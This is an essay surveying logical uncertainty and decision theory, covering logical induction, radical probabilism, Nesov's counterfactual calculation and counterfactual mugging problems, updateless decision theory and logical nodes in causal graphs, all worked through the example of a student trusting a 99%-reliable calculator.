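Garrabrant and colleagues prove many more results, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any market that lacked the property. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy one share when it was low and sell it when it was high, never risking more than the price of one share. The limiting prices are coherent, and a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1.

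A program could make the price of every provable sentence reach $1 by pricing each sentence at $0 until it found a proof, then raising the price to $1. Logical induction is more interesting because its prices can be accurate long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Each single case can be proved by running the program, though the run on input n might take 2^n days. The price on day n of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved formulas kept turning out to be right.

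The result holds for any series of theorems that a fast program can list, however long their proofs are. If a fast program lists programs that all halt, the prices also come to reflect that they halt. The prices can't settle every question about halting. If a program never halts and the axioms cannot prove it, the price of "it halts" stays above $0 forever. But the price on day n of "it halts within f(n) steps" approaches $0 as n grows, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. A sensible person treats a program that has already run for a year in roughly the same way, doubting that it will halt soon without ruling out that it will halt eventually.

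Finally, for any series of sentences that a fast program can list, today's price comes to match the market's own expected value for the price on a chosen later day, so the prices leave no predictable change for later. Likewise, a student who expects a calculation to leave her probability for an answer at 0.8 on average should already give that answer 0.8 before she starts.

### How a result enters

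When a computation finishes, the deductive process adds its output as a theorem. Worlds in which the program printed something else are then no longer plausible, and the price of the correct output goes to $1. The price may not reach $1 that same day, because the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any single day.

The process must not make mistakes. Suppose somebody used the student's calculator as a source of theorems, adding the corresponding sentence whenever it displayed "even". One display in a hundred would add a false sentence, and the process would eventually also output a proof that the sentence is false. No world agrees with both, so from that day there would be no plausible worlds in which to measure a trader's worth, and that worth could never rise above its earlier level. No trader would then count as exploiting the market, so any prices would satisfy the criterion.

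A display can therefore enter the framework only as a claim about the world, such as "the calculator showed 'even' for formula 12". *Logical Induction* says little about such claims, but notes that the framework needs only a set of basic sentences and a process that outputs statements about them. Some of these sentences could be about the pixels of a webcam image and others about mathematics, so one market could do induction on both. Garrabrant and colleagues leave developing this idea to later work.

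"Logical Induction" proves two relevant results. The first is that prices conditional on a further sentence also form a logical inductor, for the axioms together with that sentence. This also works for an endless series of added sentences, provided a fast program can list them, but there is no reason to expect a calculator's errors to follow such a program. The second result concerns symbols that the axioms do not mention, which can stand for a series of observations. On these, the limiting prices do at least as well, up to a constant factor, as Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which considers every computable pattern and favours simple ones.

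Neither result gives the student her 0.99. The axioms of arithmetic contain nothing about calculators, so the connection between the display and Q has to come from experience, such as a long record in which the process reports the display for each formula and proves the formula's parity much later. A trader that noticed 99% of the "even" displays had been right could buy "Q is even" after each such display whenever it cost less than 99 cents. If three quarters of the formulas were even, about 99.7% of those displays would be right, and the price should rise to match. The market would arrive at this figure directly, without separating the prior from the weight of evidence.

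For this to work reliably, the published framework's traders would also need access to the displays. They currently have access to the date and the prices, but not to what the process has emitted. With the displays, a market could treat them much as the student does before a proof. After a proof, it could treat them much as the ideal reasoner does, taking a wrong display only as evidence that the calculator is unreliable.

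### Learning without certainty

In a 2020 talk, Demski connected logical induction with radical probabilism, a view the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had developed decades earlier, and said their main insight was more or less the same. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey rejected the idea that only learning something for certain can justify a change of belief.

Suppose the calculator's display is so dim that the student can only say it is 80% likely to read "even". There is no sentence about the display that she has learned with certainty. Jeffrey's rule averages what she would believe in each case:

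$$0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.794$$

Demski prefers an equivalent method called virtual evidence. The observer treats her glimpse as an observation that is four times as likely if the display reads "even" as if it reads "odd", rather than jumping to 80% without explanation. Bayes' rule then also gives her 0.794.

Both methods keep fixed how confident she would be about Q if she knew what the display said. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* calls this condition rigidity, and ordinary Bayesian updating requires it too. Squinting at a dim screen satisfies rigidity, but noticing that Q is a product violates it, because her confidence in "even" given a display of "even" then rises from 0.99 to 0.997. A logical inductor's prices can also violate rigidity. They change from day to day as more traders with more time take part, and the new prices need not be the old ones conditional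 on anything. This seems right for an agent that learns by thinking, but it means the simple formula no longer determines the new credence. The requirement that changes should not be predictable constrains the new credence much less than the formula did.

### Learning from rewards

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, deals with choice more directly than logical induction, which doesn't choose actions. The agent in the paper faces an endless series of decisions. For each one, it picks an option and estimates the reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is an efficiently computable rule that recommends an option and promises a specific reward.

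The theory requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets. It also requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis whose promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's own estimates, by following its recommendations from time to time. The agent may keep ignoring the hypothesis between tests only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in those tests keeps growing. An agent can meet both requirements by running an auction in which hypotheses bid for the right to choose, and the winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

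Suppose the agent answers parity questions, sees the calculator's display with each one, and earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. One hypothesis is to give the answer on the display, with a promised reward of 0.98. These answers are right 99% of the time, so following the hypothesis earns at least the promised reward on average. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.98 on all but finitely many questions. Since the agent must not overestimate its rewards, it must also earn at least 0.98 on average.

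In this theory, the agent doesn't have to classify a fallible report as mathematical or empirical evidence, because it learns from its rewards whether relying on the report works. But somebody else has to mark the answers correctly, and the agent learns only about options it has tried. The theory also gives the agent an estimate of its reward rather than a credence that Q is even, which is a drawback if we want to use the same belief in several different decisions. It is a separate question whether an agent should use such estimates to choose its policies before a calculation has ruled anything out.

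### Limits

Logical induction shows that credences about uncomputed outputs can be orderly, but it is not a practical way to get them. The algorithm searches for prices by brute force over every sentence that any of its traders mentions. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time abysmal and compare the algorithm with Solomonoff's method, which has been useful in theory although no computer can run it. Logical induction also cannot concentrate on one question, so Savage's bettor, who wants to know whether one digit is worth computing, would first have to price a vast number of irrelevant sentences.

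There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were provable. Someone could then test whether a sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day after the named day, for some margin, on which the price was too low. The first search would end if the sentence were provable, and the second would end if it weren't, because an unprovable sentence's price settles below $1. The program can't exist, because no test can decide whether any given sentence is provable.

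Even with unlimited time, the criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. If somebody replaced all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with zeros, the result would still be a logical inductor. The student's test is on a particular day, so the criterion alone can't justify her 0.5.

Every consistent system that includes Robinson arithmetic proves the same outputs for halting programs, so the market's probabilities for those outputs converge to the same values whichever of these systems it uses, though perhaps at different speeds. For programs that never halt, the final probabilities may depend on the axioms. For example, if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent with the added false axiom that it is inconsistent. A market based on this larger system would give a probability approaching 1 to the claim that a search for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic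 will halt, although the search never will.

Generalisations cause a further difficulty. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, its price stays below $1 however many even numbers the deductive process checks. A better algorithm would not help, because a theorem shows that no computable method whose probabilities become coherent in the limit can guarantee that enough successful examples will bring the price to $1.

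## Whether a report counts in the case where it would have been different

The student has typed Q into her calculator, the display has shown "even", and she is 99% sure that Q is even. Omega now tells her about a counterfactual case in which she typed the same formula into the same calculator on the same occasion, but the display showed "odd". In that case, Omega will fill in her test sheet instead of her, using whichever answer she chooses now. Should she choose "even" or "odd"?

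Vladimir Nesov, who also proposed the rule about playing chicken, posed this problem in 2011 and called it Counterfactual Calculation. Nesov wanted to compare what people learn from a display with what they learn by reasoning. A proof that Q is even seems to apply in every possible world, since Q's parity is the same in all of them. The problem tests whether a fact someone reads off a display applies as widely.

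The argument for "even" is that Q is the same in both cases, so its parity is too, and she is 99% sure that it is even. The calculator in the counterfactual case has therefore almost certainly made one of its rare errors, so she shouldn't let Omega copy its answer onto the sheet.

The argument for "odd" starts from what the student in the counterfactual case would write if Omega let her. Her calculator is equally good and showed "odd", so she is 99% sure that Q is odd and would write that, and nobody would criticise her for it. Before looking, the student would also have wanted her sheet to match the display, whichever answer it showed.

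### Choosing before looking

One way to settle this is to work out which plan she should have made before typing anything in. At that point, she gave a probability of 0.495 to each of the two possibilities in which the calculator is right and 0.005 to each of the two in which it is wrong.

Suppose that whenever the display shows "odd", Omega fills in the sheet by predicting what she would have told it if the display had shown "even". Her plan has to specify what she writes on her own sheet after "even", and what she tells Omega to write where the display shows "odd". There are four such plans:

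| Her own sheet, after "even" | Omega's sheet, after "odd" | Probability that the sheet is right |
|---|---|---|
| "even" | "even" | 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5 |
| "even" | "odd" | 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99 |
| "odd" | "odd" | 0.005 + 0.495 = 0.5 |
| "odd" | "even" | 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01 |

If "even" goes on both sheets, the answer is right only when Q is even, so using the calculator doesn't help her. If each sheet matches its display, the answer is right whenever the calculator is. By this method, she should write "even" herself and tell Omega to write "odd".

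Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed an early version of this way of choosing, which became known as updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for a later version. Let f be a complete policy, which specifies an output for every input the agent might receive. Its expected utility is

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f, E)\, U(E)$$

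where E is a possible course of events, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how good E is. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility before it receives any input. When an input arrives, the agent only has to look up what that policy prescribes.

The agent still uses what it sees. Under the best plan in the table, the student writes "even" because her display showed "even". But she uses the display only to see which part of the plan applies, not to recalculate which plan is best.

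Problems in which people regret being able to change their minds motivated this way of choosing. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin and asks for a small payment if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays a large sum to anyone who would have paid on tails. Agreeing to pay looks like a good deal before the toss, but paying looks like a pure loss once the coin has landed tails. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that the two most common decision theories would recommend agreeing in advance but would recommend against paying after tails. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009, five months before Dai's proposal.

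An updateless agent pays, because paying was the better policy before the toss. *Another attempt to explain UDT* compares such an agent to someone who wakes up unsure whether it is Monday or Tuesday and acts as if it were both. The student in Nesov's problem similarly has to choose for both of her displays at once.

### How Omega decides whom to ask

The figures of 0.5 and 0.99 depend on an assumption about how often Omega would have asked her if Q had been odd. Nesov's story does not specify this, and several readers noticed that the answer depends on it.

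One of them imagined that Omega picks a world at random. Suppose there are a hundred copies of the exam, all with the same Q, and the calculator is right in ninety-nine of them. Omega visits one copy, asks the student there, and writes her reply on the sheet in every copy where the calculator's display differs from hers.

If she tells Omega to write what her own display shows, all hundred sheets carry the same answer. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, Omega has visited a copy whose calculator was right, and every sheet is right. Otherwise every sheet is wrong, so the average is 99 right answers. If she tells Omega to write the opposite of her own display, each sheet matches the display of its own copy, and exactly 99 are right every time, which gives the same average. The reader who described this version preferred the second policy because it avoids the small risk of getting every sheet wrong,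 but that reason has nothing to do with Q.

This calculation differs from the earlier one in the cases where Q is odd. In those cases, a reply of "even" would spoil ninety-nine sheets. But if Omega chooses its copy at random, it will seldom find a student who has seen "even", so she will seldom have the chance to do that damage. The earlier calculation assumed that Omega always fills in the "odd" sheets with whatever she would have said after seeing "even", however unlikely that display was.

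Omega might instead visit only students whose calculator was right. The visit would then prove that Q is even, and she should reply "even".

Under the earlier assumption, when the display shows "odd", Omega has to work out what the student would have said after "even", and it might do this by simulating her in detail. If the simulated student has the same experience as a real one, then a student who seems to see "even" and meet Omega can't tell whether she is real or simulated. The probability that a real student sees "even" and Q is even is 0.495, and the probability that a real student sees "even" and Q is odd is 0.005. For simulated students, these figures are reversed. She should therefore be only 50% confident that Q is even. Her reply affects a sheet only if she is simulated, and in that case Q is probably odd. So a student who updates on everything she knows, including the possibility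 that she is a simulation, reaches the updateless answer. This argument is of little help if Omega can predict her reply without producing anything that has experiences.

Slepnev asked where the two cases begin to differ. If Omega changes only what appears on the screen, the altered display is unrelated to Q, and she should reply "even". If Omega repairs a fault inside the calculator and this changes the display to "odd", then "odd" is correct and she should reply "odd". The student's calculator makes random errors, so the natural reading is that some random event inside it went differently, but that alone doesn't establish which display is wrong.

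### Which displays to count

Most of these versions differ in which displays she should count as evidence when she chooses an answer for the other sheet. Two equally reliable displays that disagree cancel out, because

$$0.5 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.99$$

This gives three possible results:

| Displays she counts | Probability that Q is even | Version of the story |
|---|---|---|
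| Her own "even" | 0.99 | Omega changes only what the screen shows |
| Her own "even" and the other "odd" | 0.5 | Omega visits a copy of the exam at random |
| The other "odd" | 0.01 | Omega fills in every "odd" sheet |

People who find one reply obvious have usually settled on one of these rows without noticing the others. Those who argue for "even" count only the display in front of her as evidence about Q, and treat the counterfactual "odd" as just part of Omega's description of the case. Those who argue for "odd" count only the display from the same case as the sheet.

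What she knew before using the calculator applies in both cases, so she can count it in every row. If she had noticed that Q was a product, she would have started at 0.75 instead of 0.5. In the last row, her probability that Q is even would then be about 0.03, so she would still favour "odd". She would need to start above 0.99 to prefer "even". If she had already tried another equally reliable calculator and seen "even", she would start at exactly 0.99, and "even" and "odd" would be equally probable.

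This suggests why a proof seems to apply in every case. When people imagine a calculator showing something else, they normally leave their own earlier reasoning unchanged. Omega's question changes only the display, so a proof that the student worked out the day before is available in both cases and counts in both.

### A coin, a theorem prover and a proof

McAllister asked whether it mattered that Q was a mathematical formula. Suppose the student shakes a sealed box with a coin in it and puts it on a table. The test question is whether the coin landed heads. She scans the box with a scanner that is right 99% of the time, with random errors. It shows "heads". Omega asks what to write in the case where the coin landed as it actually did but the scanner showed "tails".

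The four probabilities and the results for each plan are the same as before. Nesov agreed that the two problems were alike in every relevant respect. The coin also makes it easier to see that Omega has told her that the coin landed the same way in both cases, but not that it landed heads. If she assumes that the counterfactual scanner must be the wrong one, she is relying on her own scanner.

Now suppose that she has a theorem prover that never displays a wrong answer but sometimes runs out of time and still shows "working". It finishes nine times in ten, whatever the parity of Q. It has displayed "even", and Omega asks her what to write in the case where the prover still shows "working". In that case, Omega predicts what she would have told it if the prover had finished.

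Here she should pass on the prover's answer. If Q is odd, a finished prover would have shown "odd" and she would have told Omega "odd", so every sheet is right. If she had ignored the prover and chosen "even" for all the unfinished cases, she would have been right only 95% of the time:

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

Omega could instead predict her reply to a display of "even" whatever Q is, although the prover could never show "even" when Q is odd. Then either reply would be right half the time, because a display of "working" is no evidence about whether Q is even. So she never does worse by replying "even". The updateless method therefore doesn't generally rule out using an observation from one case in another. Whether she should do so depends on how the reply that Omega uses would vary with Q, and on whether the display in the other case is evidence against it.

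Nesov described a harder variant and suggested calling it "Counterfactual Proof". In the actual case, the student has used a method that is wrong one time in a trillion, such as a carefully checked proof, and it shows that Q is even. In the counterfactual case, she has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". According to Nesov, the updateless method still requires her to follow the old calculator.

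The three ways of counting evidence now give very different results. If she counts only the proof, she should be almost certain that Q is even. If she counts only the old calculator, her probability is 0.1. But if she counts both, the odds are

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 0.1}{0.9} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{11}$$

in favour of "even". When the two displays came from the same calculator, counting both produced a tie, so the reply hardly mattered. Here it matters a great deal. If Omega visits a world at random, she should obviously trust the proof, because she would almost never have found a proof of "even" if Q were odd.

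Nesov's answer is right only if Omega fills in every sheet on which the old calculator showed "odd", and bases its entry on what she would have said if she had a proof of "even". She would then be right on nine in ten of those sheets if she followed the calculator and one in ten if she followed the proof, so she does better to follow the calculator. When Q is odd, this requires Omega to predict how she would respond to a mistaken proof that she would produce once in a trillion attempts.

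Nesov took the variant to show that even logical knowledge seems to apply only to the event that produced it. That is too strong as a general claim, since a proof often ought to decide what goes on the other sheet. Nesov also asked whether something we think of as logical knowledge could fail to apply in some counterfactual case. It could, if in that case the proof was never found and Omega would have used her reply whatever Q was.

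### Whether all knowledge comes from a display

McAllister was unsure what Nesov was contrasting with observation. A person asked whether 2 + 2 is even might picture two pairs of dots, or run through a short proof and check each line. McAllister argued that either method relies on an imperfect calculator made of brain tissue, an argument close to Hume's about the fallibility of reason. McAllister thought that if a counterfactual version of the person got a different answer, the person would still want that version's sheet to match that answer.

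This seems wrong for 2 + 2. Suppose that earlier sums and other people's agreement have made someone 99.99% sure that 2 + 2 is even, and that they slip in such a sum once in a thousand times. In a counterfactual case where they have just slipped and got "odd", the odds in favour of "even" are still

$$\frac{0.9999 \times 0.001}{0.0001 \times 0.999} \approx 10$$

The two cases share evidence that is too strong for a single result to overturn. McAllister's claim is more plausible for a long calculation that nobody has done before, such as the student's own working on Q.

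Nesov accepted that in some sense all knowledge resembles a display, but replied that a person still needs some definite procedure for reasoning about how their methods can fail. Logic is part of that procedure, which they simply carry out. The student, for example, multiplies 0.5 by 0.99 to compare her plans. She doesn't treat the result as an instrument reading and ask what Omega should do if she had multiplied differently. That would lead to a regress like the one in Carroll's dialogue, where the Tortoise keeps demanding another premise before he will accept the conclusion.

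McAllister had made a similar distinction for updateless agents. Such an agent may be uncertain whether Q is even and assign that a probability. It is not uncertain in the same way about whether one policy has a higher expected utility than another, but just runs the calculation that picks the best one. The agent's builder could worry about whether it works as intended, but that worry is not part of the agent's calculation.

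This is a good account of how the agent's reasoning is organised, but it doesn't show that the calculation is immune to error. If the student had time, she could check her multiplication, and the result would be one more piece of evidence. Nesov said it was unclear how to combine the two levels seamlessly. This is difficult because the agent can doubt any step but always has to take some step without doubting it.

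### Two kinds of probability

McAllister and Nesov also disagreed about what the probabilities in the problem refer to. McAllister modelled it with a hundred programs, each of which describes a world. The calculator works in ninety-nine of these worlds and fails in one. If the student's reply copies her own display, all hundred sheets are right when Omega's question reaches her in a world with a working calculator, and none are right otherwise. McAllister gave this a probability of one half:

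$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50$$

If she tells Omega the opposite of her display, 99 sheets are right either way.

Nesov objected to the probability of one half, arguing that Omega asks its question when the display shows "even", and the calculator is right in 99% of such cases. McAllister replied that 99% is the share of worlds in which the calculator works, whereas the half expresses uncertainty about Q, which has the same parity in every world. In McAllister's model, Omega's question comes from worlds that show "even", and those are the ninety-nine worlds where the calculator works if and only if Q is even.

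Nesov preferred to use a single program and treat its possible histories as the possible worlds, including histories in which arithmetic comes out wrong. McAllister then redid the problem this way, assuming that the calculator's reliability doesn't depend on which display appears. The policies again came out at 0.5 and 0.99, up to a change of scale.

The disagreement therefore did not change the recommendation, but McAllister's distinction is useful. Q has the same parity in every world, so the student who tells Omega "odd" cannot defend her choice by saying that it helps more worlds than it harms. If Q is even, her policy makes the answer wrong in every world where the calculator fails and gains nothing in any other. She can then say only that she did not know Q was even when she compared the policies.

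### One logical fact and several calculators

Causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, make some of these choices explicit. Each node stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. Once we know the values of all the nodes with arrows into a given node, only the things it influences can provide further evidence about it.

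Ordinary graphs of this kind misrepresent calculators. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2013) imagines Mayan engineers who build a multiplying device from cords and pegs, and Chinese mapmakers of the same era who automate the abacus. The two groups have never had contact, and each enters 758,439 × 990,452 into its device. Before anyone sees a result, it is reasonable to assign a probability of one half to the third digit being even.

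If the Chinese machine shows an odd third digit, the Mayan machine will almost certainly show one too. (The product is 751,197,424,428.) But a graph with two unconnected nodes, one for each machine, leaves the probability of an odd digit on the Mayan machine at one half.

Adding physical causes that the machines might share doesn't help. Suppose someone inspects both machines thoroughly and finds that each multiplies correctly. The graph already includes the state of each machine, so any shared physical history is then irrelevant and the results become independent again. That would be correct for two dice. If we knew everything about how one die was thrown, we would learn nothing more about its result by seeing the other. But a person can know exactly how two calculators work and still learn from one what the other will show, because they haven't done the multiplication.

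Altair describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's solution, which adds a node to the graph for the product, with an arrow to each machine's result. This logical node represents uncertainty about a logical fact. When someone reads the Chinese machine's result, they update their probabilities for the product and for the Mayan machine's result.

The student can draw the same graph with Q at the top and an arrow to each of several calculators. After her calculator shows "even", she should expect a second one of the same quality to show "even" with probability

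$$0.99 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.9802$$

Without the node for Q, she would expect it with probability 0.5. If the second calculator shows "odd", her credence in "even" returns to 0.5. If a third then shows "even", her credence rises to 0.99 again, because the first two displays cancel out.

The case of a second calculator in the next room is therefore clear from the graph. The counterfactual display is harder to place in the graph, because it belongs to the same calculator on the same occasion, and only one of the two displays ever appeared. When Omega visits one of a hundred copies of the exam, the copies behave much like separate calculators, but it is less obvious that the actual and counterfactual cases in Nesov's story should.

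### Cutting the arrow

As Altair explains, we can model a counterfactual value for a node by removing the arrows into it and setting its value by hand. For the student, this means cutting the arrow from Q to the display and setting the display to "odd". The display is then not evidence about Q, because its value was set by hand.

Her credence in Q after the cut depends on whether she first takes the actual display into account. Under Pearl's full procedure for counterfactuals, she first uses the display of "even" to raise her credence in Q to 0.99. She then cuts the arrow and changes the display, which leaves her credence at 0.99 and supports the reply "even". In the discussion of Nesov's problem, one reader cut the arrow without first using the actual display and got 0.5, because nothing then connected Q with any display. If she instead leaves the arrow in place and conditions her original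 credences on an "odd" display, she gets 0.01.

Nesov found Pearl's counterfactuals unenlightening because they stop at an explicit definition. The criticism has some merit here. The graph helps by keeping the three operations apart, but it doesn't show which of them matches Omega's question. She needs to know what Omega would do in each case to work that out.

Logical nodes raise a further problem when an agent's own decision is one of them. In timeless decision theory, which Altair describes, the agent treats its decision as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere, for example inside a predictor. The agent then considers what would follow if that output were different.

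The philosopher Gary Drescher described a case in which this goes wrong. Suppose a box contains $1 million if exactly one of two computations outputs 1. One computation, D, simulates the agent's decision, and the other, E, has nothing to do with the agent. The agent has seen that the money is there, so it can infer that if D outputs 1, E outputs 0, and if D outputs 0, E outputs 1. If it takes this inference to show that E depends on D, it will absurdly conclude that it can control E by deciding differently.

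Yudkowsky suggested treating facts learned by observation differently from facts learned by mathematical reasoning. The money in the box depends on both D and E, so the graph should have an arrow from each to the box. When the agent considers a different output for D, the contents of the box change and E stays the same. But if a proof shows that two programs must always give the same output, an agent that considers a different output for one should change the other's output too.

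Drescher doubted that this distinction would hold. If an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, it is unclear whether the agent has learned this through the machine's mathematical reasoning or by observing a screen. Burge and Kripke would disagree about this. But for the graph, how the report was produced may matter more than whether it is called reasoning or observation. What the agent saw in the box depended on a completed run of D, whereas a proof that two programs agree need not depend on what either of them outputs. Yudkowsky hoped to find a principle along these lines but admitted that the rule looked somewhat ad hoc. Altair notes that nobody has an algorithm for deciding where logical nodes belong or what probabilities to attach to them.

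Schwarz has criticised a more basic part of this approach. Functional decision theory, a later theory from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one. Yudkowsky and Soares did not explain how to calculate what would follow. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice, which is an ordinary contingent matter.

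That suggestion works well for the student's reply. She can compare being the kind of student who tells Omega "even" with being the kind who tells it "odd" without supposing anything false about arithmetic. She still needs a credence in Q's parity, half of which goes to something impossible, but she already had that problem before Omega arrived.

### Believing one thing and planning another

If Omega fills in every "odd" sheet, an updateless student gives two answers that look inconsistent. She writes "even" on her own sheet because she is 99% sure that Q is even. She then tells Omega to answer the same question with "odd", although she thinks this will almost certainly be wrong.

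Her beliefs are consistent. Her credence of 0.99 is correct for betting on Q in her own situation. Her reply to Omega is part of a policy that she evaluated with her earlier credences, and which was right 99% of the time. Similarly, someone who buys insurance and has no accident can agree that the premium brought them nothing this year and still think that buying the insurance was a good decision.

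Nesov noted that on an updateless analysis, observational knowledge is either not knowledge or is knowledge only in the sense that people should bet a certain way. Nesov was not satisfied with this, because someone who looks at a calculator seems to *find out* the answer, and the analysis does not explain what finding out consists in. The complaint is fair, because the table of plans shows what the student should do in response to a display, but the table would be the same if she had no beliefs about Q after seeing the display and merely followed instructions.

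A more modest conclusion is that the 99% describes how reliably displays of "even" go with even numbers. She can use it to infer Q's parity from the display she has. To use that inference on another sheet, she also has to know how likely Omega was to act on such a reply if Q were odd. This extra condition makes no difference for most everyday purposes, because people rarely have to fill in sheets for situations they aren't in.

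The insurance comparison fails in one respect, because the accident that didn't happen could have happened. Similarly, in the coin version, the coin could have landed tails, and "tails" would then have been the right reply. But if Q is even, it could not have been odd, so the student would be giving up a correct answer in a possible case to get correct answers in impossible ones. She can't tell this while she is unsure of Q. If she later worked out the formula and became certain that Q was even, she would have to decide whether to still base her answer to Omega on her original 50%.

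## Whether to act on logical possibilities that calculation has ruled out

Nesov had raised this question two years before the calculator problem, with money at stake. In the original *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega asks for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and gives $10,000 on heads to anyone who would have paid. Before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth nothing, and a policy of paying is worth

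$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

dollars. Someone who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract that would cost them $1,000 if they refused. But Omega explains the game only after the toss.

One reader replied that there might just as well be a being called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. With these figures, someone who expects to meet one of the two should plan to pay Omega only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33%. This problem doesn't arise in Nesov's story because the person has already met Omega and has no reason to expect No-mega. The problem matters more for an agent that has to choose its policy before it knows what kind of world it lives in.

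Later that year, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 8. Omega has found that the digit is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid in the even case. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit and thinks it is 50% likely to be odd expects the same $4,950 from a policy of paying. Once they have worked it out, they know that the case in which they win is impossible. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that this makes a difference because the digit, unlike a coin toss, could not have turned out otherwise.

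### Editing the agent's program

If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if it were even. Nesov used the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. Suppose the agent is a program that calls a subroutine to calculate the digit and pays if the digit is even. If Omega runs this program unchanged, the subroutine returns "odd" and the program never reaches the instruction to pay. So Omega makes a copy, replaces the call to the subroutine with "even", and runs the copy. The edited program contains no contradiction, because it no longer calculates the digit.

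| The agent's program | Run as written | Run with "even" written in | Omega gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if the digit is even | does not pay | pays | $10,000 |
| Pays if the digit is odd | pays | does not pay | nothing |
| Always pays | pays | pays | $10,000 |

Omega can do the same with a coin by replacing "heads" with "tails" in the agent's memory. The coin is easier because its result is a single stored value, whereas a program might calculate the digit in tangled code with no separate subroutine. Nesov answered that the question itself determines what to change, because an agent deciding what to do if the digit is even must somehow represent the digit's parity.

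A reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in decimal would get 38, from 30 + 8. A machine that multiplies in binary never needs 3 × 3 as a separate step, so it would still get 39. Nesov replied by asking which 3 × 3 the reader meant, because on this account a fact must be located in a particular system before anyone can change it. This position is consistent, but it has the awkward result that two programs with identical behavior could get different amounts from Omega because their programmers arranged the steps differently.

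Wei Dai objected that Omega could use 0 instead of a digit of pi. Omega would then ask for $100 because 0 is even, and claim that it would have paid $10,000 if 0 were odd. An agent uses the fact that 0 is even throughout its arithmetic, so there is no obvious place to make the edit. Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were. Omega's answer depends on how somebody programmed it. An agent that knew Omega's program, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself to get the answer Omega rewards, so no way of making decisions would be stable in all problems of this kind. Nesov agreed that the edit for "1 is even" would be hard and unintuitive, but thought it was the same sort of operation.

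Dai seems to be right that the question has no single answer in general, but it does have one in some versions of the problem. Omega might compute what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was even. This has an objective answer, because Omega can run the agent's program on that input. But it works only if the agent believes the claim without checking. An agent that checks will find that the digit is odd, so there is still no fact about what it would do after correctly verifying that the digit is even.

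Dai later suggested treating the problem as uncertainty about one's own program, much like the student's uncertainty about whether Omega is simulating her. An agent whose subroutine has returned "even" can't tell whether it is the original program or an edited copy, so its credence in each parity stays at 50% and it should pay. This agent can accept that the digit could not have been different. The argument again works only if the copy has the agent's point of view, and it fails if the agent can check the digit by another method that Omega's edit didn't change.

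### Comparing proofs

Slepnev proposed another account in 2012, in a discussion below the post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. If the digit is odd, anyone can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent does not pay", because a false "if" part makes both true, as in the five-and-ten problem. But one proof may be much longer than the other. For a program that pays when the digit is even, the first proof only has to follow the program's instructions, while the second has to calculate the digit to show that the "if" part is false. Slepnev suggested that Omega should believe the statement with the shorter proof.

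This way, Omega doesn't have to find the right subroutine. But another reader asked what would happen if the digit's parity had a very short proof. The agent might then be unable to make the proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" shorter than the proof of the competing statement, and it would miss out on the $10,000 through no fault of its own. Proof lengths also depend on which theorems Omega may use as axioms.

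Slepnev answered that a logical fact may work as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. If Omega used an obvious falsehood such as 1 ≠ 1, the agent would already have known the answer and would never have wanted to commit to paying. This restriction is reasonable, but an agent often cannot tell whether a fact meets it. People may strongly suspect that a calculation such as repeated hashing has no shortcut, yet have no proof. An agent that is too weak to prove or disprove the fact will usually also be too weak to prove that doing so is hard.

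### Writing a successor

The 2012 post itself argues that agents have a reason to go on paying after they have calculated the digit:

1. An agent that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a program that will face Omega's offer. The program will have enough computing power to calculate the digit, and the agent will receive its winnings.
2. All that matters about the program is whether it pays when Omega asks.
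3. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
4. An agent that is 50% confident of each should accept that bet, so it writes a program that pays.
5. The program therefore pays even when it has a proof that the digit is even.
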